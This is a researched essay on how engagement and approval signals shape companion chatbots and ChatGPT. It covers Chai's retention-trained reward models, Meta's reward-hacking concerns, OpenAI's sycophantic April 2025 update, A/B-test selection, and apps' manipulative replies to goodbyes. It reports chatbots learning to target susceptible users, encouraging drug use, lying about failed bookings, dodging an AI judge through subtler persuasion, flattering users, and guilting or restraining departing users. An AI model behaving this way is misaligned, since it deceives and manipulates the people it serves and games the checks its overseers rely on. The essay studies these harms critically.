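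This speed comes from replacing retention with an approval signal. In Chai's own test, the reward model that did best on the quick measure did worst on the slow one, which is a reason for caution. Choices between two replies may predict retention better than conversation length does, but finding out would take more 30-day tests. Beauchamp recognised a version of this problem when he said he could make any model 20% funnier, as users judge it, by training it to swear, and questioned whether such gains were more than superficial.

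Chai also began to combine models, which it calls blending. The app sends each request to one of the models at random, so if one is clever and another is funny, the user experiences a single character who is both. Chai says its research on blending showed a 30% improvement in retention. By the time of the interview, the app was choosing from 16 drafts per reply instead of 4. Beauchamp said a reward model can start from the simple question of whether the user will respond.

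Chai now also uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring replies, which removes the limit of best-of-*N* selection. In a recent announcement, the company says it applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as GPT-J. It used ten times as much computing as before and reports that the gains have not levelled off. Chai's *Applied Research* page lists "monetization and engagement" as metrics that rise when the AI gets better.

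Beauchamp defended the approach in the Latent Space interview. He said that after 40 minutes of TikTok he feels lazy and thinks he has wasted his time, but that people who chat with an AI are taking part in something and have no "sense of remorse". He thought there was "something intrinsically healthy" about chatting, and mentioned users with eating disorders or depression who had said the app helped them. He also argued that companies can't trick consumers, because anyone who is bored with Chai can try Character.AI the next day.

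The point about taking part is plausible, since a chat stops when the user stops writing. The testimonials are weaker evidence, because people the app harmed may have left or may not blame it. A user who switches freely between Chai and Character.AI is still only choosing between two companion apps. That competition rewards the more engaging app, but it doesn't test whether either is better for the user than an evening without them. Beauchamp put the average session at 90 minutes.

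The company has since started talking about wellbeing. In PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a press release in the form of an interview, Beauchamp says a new safety system is meant to protect users' "long-term wellbeing". The release describes content moderation and staff who try to break the safeguards, but it gives no data on users' wellbeing.

### Why Meta limited its use of user signals

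Meta trained its own chat characters for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company built models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would react with a thumbs-up. Meta used these predictions to help choose which drafts became training examples. It decided against using them directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could too easily raise its score by exploiting flaws in the predictions (reward hacking).

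The flaws came from how users gave approval. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so the model favoured flattery. They seldom rewarded clarifying questions, even when these led to better answers, so the model favoured wordy replies. Approval rates also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so the model could score well by recognising the activity instead of evaluating the reply.

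Meta's main reward came instead from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Even this approach went wrong in the twelfth version of the chatbot. On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In a live test, total use fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard for an imperfect reward model, and afterwards kept the predicted win rate below 65%.

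That limit stops Meta from optimising for a faulty estimate of engagement, but it wouldn't block a version that actually raised engagement by making people dependent. Nie and colleagues report results for engagement, safety and how well characters follow their instructions, but no measure of users' wellbeing.

### Singling out susceptible users

An average can also hide what a chatbot does to a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from simulated users. Another language model played the users and gave the verdicts. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what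 had earned approval and less of what hadn't.

The experiments used four situations. In one, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, for example to take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users, who couldn't see the failure, disliked being told about it. The other two involved political opinions and advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and violence, and it claimed to have made bookings that had failed.

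Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible and had the rest react sensibly. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Some invented numbers show why so few are enough. Suppose ordinary users approve of 80% of honest replies and 10% of encouraging ones, while susceptible users approve of 30% and 90%. The average approval for three ways of behaving is then:

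- honest with everyone: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0%
- encouraging with everyone: 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6%
- encouraging only with the susceptible: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2%

Training that maximises approval moves towards the third. A team watching the average would see the harm as an improvement of 1.2 percentage points.

The chatbot needs some way to tell users apart. In the main experiment, the background text made this easy by describing susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but when Williams and colleagues removed these descriptions, the chatbot still targeted susceptible users. In a companion app, people supply cues themselves by talking about their loneliness every night.

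The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, which could convince a company that it had fixed the problem.

The second was to have another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. It backfired in the booking task, where the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The judge was less likely to catch this. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could still learn openly harmful behaviour from borderline conversations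 that the judge let through.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the harm. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble those users' messages. An AI judge could detect the more blatant harm, but only if it was given conversations like the ones used in training.

The chatbots in these experiments were small, the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and no real people took part. Larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. The results show what this kind of training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. Three other cases provide evidence that real users' approval can reward the wrong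 behaviour: Meta's thumbs-up model, the high ratings that Claude users gave to conversations that fed false beliefs, and the overly flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had trained partly on thumbs-up data.

### Training on outcomes that take months

If the problem comes from training on users' immediate reactions, one remedy is to base rewards on how users fare later. The main obstacle is credit assignment, or working out which replies contributed to an outcome. For one user, 100 replies a day for 30 days adds up to 3,000, but a survey at the end gives a single answer for all of them.

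Recommender systems, which choose posts or videos to show people, face a similar problem. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes long-term value as a discounted sum of rewards, which in its standard form is

*V* = *R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + *γ*³*R*₃ + …

*Rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With daily steps and *γ* = 0.9, a reward 30 days from now counts about 4% as much as the same reward today. With *γ* = 0.99, it counts about 74% as much.

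Optimising over a longer horizon doesn't by itself bring the target closer to wellbeing. The review's examples of reward signals are returning to the app, uninstalling it and upgrading a subscription. If *Rₜ* is 1 on each day that someone opens a companion app, the total reward is highest for someone who opens it every day, whether or not they are dependent on it.

Some newer methods train models against simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator built from the records of 2.5 million users. It uses a person's last 150 reactions to content to predict whether they will like, share, save or dislike the next item. Because it predicts only the next reaction, it is closer to Chai's pseudo-labels than to a measure of how someone's life is going.

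Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that AI companies offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and test directly for long-term wellbeing. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is reasonable to say once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the truth. Rating each reply on its own would not penalise this.

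Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal but have not trained a chatbot with any of them. The first needs the fewest resources. It scores each reply for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or consider another person's view, though researchers would first have to check that these qualities predict better outcomes. The second needs more resources and uses a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out, so that training doesn't have to wait for the end, though somebody still has to define a good outcome. The third needs the most resources. It compares whole conversations and prefers those that leave people with less regret or a clearer view of their situation, which requires going back to users over time.

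They take seriously the objection that follow-up surveys are noisy, sparse and a risk to privacy. They reply that companies already train on engagement, which can also shape people's lives and is not audited, and that follow-ups could be voluntary and ask for very little. A chatbot can also influence survey answers, which is a harder problem. If it is rewarded for low regret, it might learn to talk people out of regretting things. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but only because the training was unstable. They expect better long-horizon training methods to make manipulation more effective.

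Companies could also use slow outcomes without training on them directly. Chai trained its reward models on immediate behaviour, then compared them by retention a month later. Another company could run the same test and survey everyone in each group on day 30, including people who had stopped using the app, about loneliness, regret and time with friends. It would need only one set of answers per user. Because it had assigned users to the groups at random, it could attribute any difference in wellbeing to the reward model without working out which of the 3,000 replies was responsible.

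## Choosing releases by A/B test

A company that keeps user behaviour out of its training data can still end up with a chatbot shaped by that behaviour if it tests several versions on its users and releases the one they come back to most. OpenAI chose a ChatGPT update partly in this way in April 2025, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily.

### Selection without training

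The process resembles evolution. Each new version of a chatbot differs from the last in many unplanned ways, because even one line added to its instructions to fix a rare problem can change how it answers everything else. The team keeps the versions that hold or raise retention and drops the rest. Accidental traits that bring users back therefore survive along with the intended ones, even if the team doesn't know what they are.

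Usefulness is one such trait, but a chatbot can keep users in easier ways. It can leave their misconceptions uncorrected, end every answer with another question, or bluff when it doesn't know something so that they don't try a rival. It can also play along when someone treats it as a partner.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of trait share the gains. Suppose a team builds ten candidates that vary at random in usefulness and in clinginess, meaning habits that bring people back without helping them. Differences in usefulness move the share of users who return each day by a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and differences in clinginess move it by 0.4. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of their combined effect is

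√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points

The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner gains about 0.77 points. The two traits contribute in proportion to their variances:

- from usefulness: 0.77 × 0.09/0.25 ≈ 0.28 points
- from clinginess: 0.77 × 0.16/0.25 ≈ 0.49 points

Nearly two thirds of the improvement comes from clinginess, though nobody intended it, because the candidates varied more in clinginess than in usefulness. If the candidates varied as much in every round, five rounds would raise daily return by nearly 4 points, about 2.5 of them from clinginess.

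On its own, this pressure has probably been too weak so far to shape chatbots' behaviour much. A decision to ship or drop a version carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among ten carries little more than three, whereas a reward model can learn from millions of labels. Building more candidates increases the pressure only slowly. The best of 100, roughly the number of models Chai could test in a week, lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

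The pressure could grow as companies test more often. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests, in September 2025 and made its founder chief technology officer for applications. A single choice between candidate models can also do a lot of damage if training has already made one of them extreme, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4o.

### How OpenAI trained the April update

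GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one updated model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

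The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights, but an example with invented weights shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the reward based on users' thumbs ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

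| Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| 20% | **0.74** | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | **0.72** |

Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight to user approval would pass on their own, because honesty would still score higher, but together they would make flattery the better strategy.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices before. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report on a method known inside OpenAI as local user preference optimisation (LUPO). ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the answers users picked. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors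 vote between two models' answers, and one person who worked on the model described a "wow" bump in daily users. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

### HH wins the test

The fullest account of what came next is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

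HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI released HH anyway, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing it the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions to tone down its responses, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

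The test users had liked HH, but the public reaction was scathing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may spot flattery more readily than most people. Online ridicule may also have made the flattery obvious to people who would otherwise have enjoyed it. Either way, the test measured what OpenAI wanted to know, which was whether users liked the model and came back.

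In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the reply. In an A/B test, the behaviour of the people being flattered decides the result. The tone team was reading the replies as part of its job and had less reason to be charmed, which helps explain why it noticed what the test had missed.

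### OpenAI's account and the newspaper's

OpenAI and the Times agree on the main point, that OpenAI put good test results ahead of its own testers' unease. OpenAI called this "the wrong call". Its release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but didn't yet use their work in release decisions.

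The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some felt the model was "slightly" off, with more concern about its tone and style. A Slack channel about sycophancy suggests that staff had identified the problem by name. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but then OpenAI had a problem with reporting as well as measurement.

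OpenAI described the earlier version it restored as having more balanced behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, called GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have undone gains in maths, science and coding.

The rollback removed the most extreme version, which had been live for only a few days, and returned hundreds of millions of people to a version that was still too flattering, though less so. It also shows a weakness of A/B tests, which compare a new version only with the current one. If the current version already flatters users, a slightly more flattering one looks like a small change, and a series of small changes can make the chatbot much more flattering without any single test detecting a problem.

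Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many crises the updates caused, and HH alone can't explain most of a problem that lasted through spring and summer.

Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction. Lambert, who researches this kind of training, thought it was a training and evaluation error. He argued that engineers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings, and that the people who lead behaviour training at AI companies didn't have retention "remotely on their radar". But the Times reports that whether users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team by April 2025. Both can be right, because the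 people who train a model don't have to think about retention for someone else to use it to choose among their candidates.

More evidence may come out in court. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on subjects including engagement, retention and sycophancy (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Eight states sued OpenAI in October over the as yet unproven allegation that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*).

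### What OpenAI promised to change

As the rollback was finishing, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The post-mortem of 2 May set out changes to the release process:

- OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of indirect measures or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good.
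- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve both its offline evaluations and its A/B tests.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who had agreed to give direct feedback.
- It would check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

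The commitment to block launches matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Before this commitment, the safety tests that could stop a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used many of its other behaviour tests to track progress. Under the new policy, the tone team's objection to HH could have stopped its release.

It still isn't a release gate in the sense used here, because OpenAI didn't state how much sycophancy would block a launch or who could overrule the testers. A promise to take testers' unease seriously is harder to keep when a launch is urgent. OpenAI later added scores for emotional reliance to its published safety results, which at least gives outsiders something to check.

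### Code Orange

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less likely to validate whatever users said. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that OpenAI's efforts to reduce sycophancy had also lowered engagement.

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", the middle of three levels of urgency that OpenAI uses for internal projects. He told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Platformer reported the same target. OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange in the spring to deal with sycophancy,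 and its work to reduce that harm contributed to the loss of growth that it was trying to reverse in October.

A company can reach a target for daily users by attracting more people or by getting existing users to return more often. If 800 million people use ChatGPT each week and 40% of them are active on a given day, it has 320 million daily users. OpenAI could increase that by 5% by adding 40 million weekly users with the same habits, or by raising the share of current users active each day from 40% to 42%. A/B tests are better suited to finding changes that raise this share, because they compare groups of existing users.

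In December 2025 Altman raised the alert to "code red", the highest level. His memo asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped produce HH. According to the Journal report that Low reposted, Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

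OpenAI has since changed its main business metric. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 2026 memo to make "time-discounted revenue", which gives less weight to money the later it arrives, their guide in place of weekly active users. The new metric favours people who pay over those who only visit, but OpenAI also plans to earn more from advertising, which depends on visits. The memo concerns business priorities, and it is not yet clear which measures will decide between versions of the chatbot.

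### The case for counting return visits

OpenAI has a reasonable defence of tracking return visits. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the app is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to". It adds that its interests match its users', since people who get real help will keep paying for a subscription.

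This is convincing for many uses. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a set of lab results and returns a month later with another set probably found the first explanation helpful. Counting monthly returns also gives OpenAI no reason to stretch a two-minute answer to twenty minutes.

Daily return is harder to defend as a measure when people use a chatbot as a companion, since loneliness can bring them back whether or not the chatbot helps them. HH is an awkward case for OpenAI because it did well on the measure the company defends.

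HH also had other intended improvements, including to memory, and users may have come back for those, so it isn't a clean counterexample. Lambert raised the possibility that HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. To find out why users came back, OpenAI would have had to test a version with the other improvements but without the thumbs-based reward. If daily return had stayed just as high, flattery would not have been the reason.

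OpenAI wrote in the same August statement that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. That is the right direction, but we can't tell from a statement of aims whether those measures would outweigh a good A/B test result.

### What an average can hide

Even a well-run test can mislead when the team looks only at averages. Suppose the mean time in a companion app rises from 20 to 21 minutes a day after an update. That is a gain of 5%, and it could mean that everybody chats for one more minute. It could also look like this:

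| Users | Minutes a day before | Minutes a day after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 1% | 200 | 300 |
| All users | 20 | 21 |

The heaviest users contributed 1% × 200 = 2 minutes to the old average and contribute 1% × 300 = 3 minutes to the new one. Their use has risen from over three hours a day to five, which accounts for the entire gain, and nobody else's use has changed. In an app with a million users, this group is 10,000 people, and some of them may be losing sleep or seeing less of their friends.

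Other common measures would not show the change. The median stays the same. So does the number of daily active users, because a person counts once whether they chat for three hours or five. Analysts often cap extreme values to reduce noise from outliers, and with a cap of 200 minutes the average in this example would stay at 20.

Real averages can also hide a group of very heavy users. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. It is unclear what period the 2% refers to. If 2% of teenagers used it for that long on a typical day, they would contribute at least 3.6 minutes to the average, about a quarter of the total. Publishing both figures is much more informative than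 publishing the average alone.

A company can apply the same approach to its A/B tests by comparing the share of users above three hours in each group, or the time spent by the top 1%. It can also identify heavy users from their behaviour before the test and check how each version affects them. But in a test with 10,000 people per group, the top 1% is only 100 people, so a version that harmed a few more of them could easily pass by chance.

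## Features that discourage users from leaving

Clingy behaviour can help a chatbot win an A/B test. The best evidence that companion apps make leaving harder comes from what happens when users say goodbye.

### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellness app Flourish. After four exchanges with a chatbot, they signed off with a line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two coders sorted the replies.

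PolyBuzz answered 59% of the goodbyes with emotional manipulation, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5%, Chai 13.5% and Flourish none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The researchers supplied the goodbyes themselves, so only the replies came from real products, although the abstract uses the phrase "real farewells". In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, so most people probably close the app without seeing such a reply.

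The coders found six tactics. The last two columns of the table come from experiments on five of them.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
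| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on talking | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

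In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then used a pop-up to tell participants that their required time was over and have them send a goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral or a manipulative reply. Participants could then stop immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say worked best, and the paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement after a goodbye "by up to 14x" is based on it. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral reply. In absolute terms, the hint added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds.

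Many of the extra messages, which a usage log would record as engagement, were further attempts to leave. In 75% of 250 conversations where people wrote again after a manipulative reply, they repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, they answered politely. After a chatbot acted out grabbing one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again after 8 pm.

Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic but not the extra time, probably because people wrote a sharp reply and left. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral reply. After 15 minutes of chat, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. The hint worked just as well after five minutes.

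Guilt played no measurable part either, but the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas later argued, according to a Harvard University summary, that companions appear to need care as well as give it, so users can come to feel responsible for them. Someone who has talked to one character for a year may well feel guilty about leaving. The participants also stopped because a timer prompted them, not because they needed to be elsewhere, so the experiment can't show how long the same replies would keep someone talking who needed to leave.

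To find out how the tactics might harm a company, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single goodbye and an imaginary app's reply. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hint had no detectable effect on either. The researchers didn't measure trust itself.

The tactic that kept users longest also harmed the company least. It would do well in an A/B test of messages and might not show up in a check on cancellations. Users could still tire of a companion that has one more thing to say every night, but this can't be seen from their reaction to a single message.

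### An audit of five apps

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined everything a new user encounters in an app besides the goodbye. They started with more than 130 apps, drawn partly from the Irish and UK Google Play stores. Among those that simulate relationships and let people customise a character, they chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

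In November 2025 a researcher recorded a scripted run through each app, first signing up, then using the free version, then subscribing and cancelling. As part of the script, the researcher also left the app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. The whole team coded the sign-up recordings. For each app, two people independently coded the rest and then compared notes.

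They were looking for dark patterns, which they defined as interfaces that manipulate information or choices to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. They recorded 276 instances, from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika:

- 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information, such as a claim that a character has "infinite" memory.
- 100 involved loaded choices. In more than half of these, the app presented the options unequally, for instance with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny "X" to decline.
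- 89 fitted neither group, including pop-up advertisements and rewards for inviting friends.

The coders disagreed about 23 of them, often over where ordinary marketing ends and manipulation begins.

The audit shows that such patterns are routine in these apps, but the totals are a poor measure of how hard an app is to leave. A tiny "X" counts as one instance, and an all-day stream of notifications might too. Many of the patterns exist to sell subscriptions, and an app with more screens has more places to put them.

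### How the other features work on users

Unprompted messages bring users back to the app when they hadn't planned to open it. Linky sent its test user dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for switching notifications on. Other messages appeal to the user's emotions, such as when a character says it was worried because the user had been away. Reminders that a user has asked for, such as one to do a breathing exercise, are different because the user chose the interruption in advance.

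Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency the first time they open the app each day, so users who skip a day miss that day's reward. Linky displays its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users see the prices when they collect it. Leftover currency is another small reason to stay, because it is worthless outside the app. Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, also discourage users from skipping a day, because they can lose the whole count.

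The same three apps also assign the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. A user who wants more affection has to put in more time or, where the company sells intimacy as an upgrade, more money. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacts warmly when the user buys it something. Some users were distressed when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, which shows how much power a company has when it controls access to a relationship.

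Memory is harder to classify because users want more of it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes lasting memory of the user as critical for a companion and optional for a tool. In the app-store reviews that Rauh and colleagues read, people complained of having to remind characters of basic facts. But memory also adds to the shared history that users would lose by switching apps. A company could keep the benefit and make leaving easier by letting users take their characters and memories elsewhere. Paradot, by contrast, told the test user that it was creating memories, then asked for an upgrade when they tried to look at them.

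Ending a message with a question can keep users in a conversation because ignoring a question feels rude. It can also be good practice, for example when a coaching chatbot asks what the user will try tomorrow. The two uses are easiest to tell apart after the user has said they are leaving. When the auditors told each character that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Linky's character asked "Why would you do that?" and Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. Nomi's character begged them to stay. HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful but ended with the character walking away. Each example is a single reply, so they don't show how often the apps respond this way.

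### Deleting the account

Character.AI made a similar appeal in a pop-up that its staff must have written or approved. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) quote it in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. When a user tried to delete an account, the pop-up asked whether they were sure and warned that they would lose "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together", along with their characters, chats and posts.

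A warning is reasonable because deletion is permanent, but a plain list of what will disappear would be enough. The line about love adds no information. Designers call this confirmshaming, which *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes as emotional language implying that the user's choice is a disappointment. Shops and newsletters used it long before chatbots did. It has more force here because the user may believe there is somebody to disappoint. However, one Reddit user who saw the screen found the word "we" manipulative and suspected it was there to make children reconsider.

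That comment comes from a set of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. Shen's team, based mainly at the University of British Columbia, gathered them from 14 forums and coded them for symptoms, causes and attempts to stop. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation, 32% conflict with other parts of life and 23% failed attempts to cut down. Immersive role-play was the main pattern in 125 of the 334 and attachment to a companion in 86, while another 13 described endless questions and answers.

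Deleting the app or otherwise trying to break the habit helped 13 people and didn't help 15. Some deleted the app and then reinstalled it. Replacing the chatbot with hobbies or outlets such as writing and gaming worked better, at least for role-players, and helped in 18 of 19 reports. Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that making an app easy to leave isn't enough if users have nothing to replace it with.

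Posts by people who already think they are addicted can't show how common addiction is, and some researchers doubt that "chatbot addiction" is a valid diagnosis. The posts are more useful for checking which features matter to heavy users. Emotional manipulation by humanlike characters or screens came up in only 11 entries, agreeable replies in 13 and the freedom to customise characters and stories in 22. People may fail to notice manipulation, so 11 is probably too low. Even so, these users wrote more about getting exactly what they wanted than about obstacles to leaving, and removing every dark pattern would not remove that attraction.

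### Designed features and learned behaviour

In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the study's senior author, Dongwook Yoon, blames "deliberate design decisions" by some companies. This criticism is fair for the deletion screen, a notification schedule or a daily reward, which somebody had to build. It is less clearly fair for a clingy goodbye, which a language model can produce without anyone asking for it. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the replies they recorded came from developers' instructions or from training.

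Reward models that favour longer conversations could train a chatbot to discourage users from leaving. Chai has used them since 2023, but it had the lowest rate of this behaviour among the five companion apps that showed it. The training method could still contribute, because the apps also differ in their models, instructions and characters. Some of the behaviour may come from users who write the characters. The researchers picked popular characters at random on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, and a jealous boyfriend who blocks the door may be following his author's description. An adult may enjoy that scene and still expect to log off without the app discouraging them.

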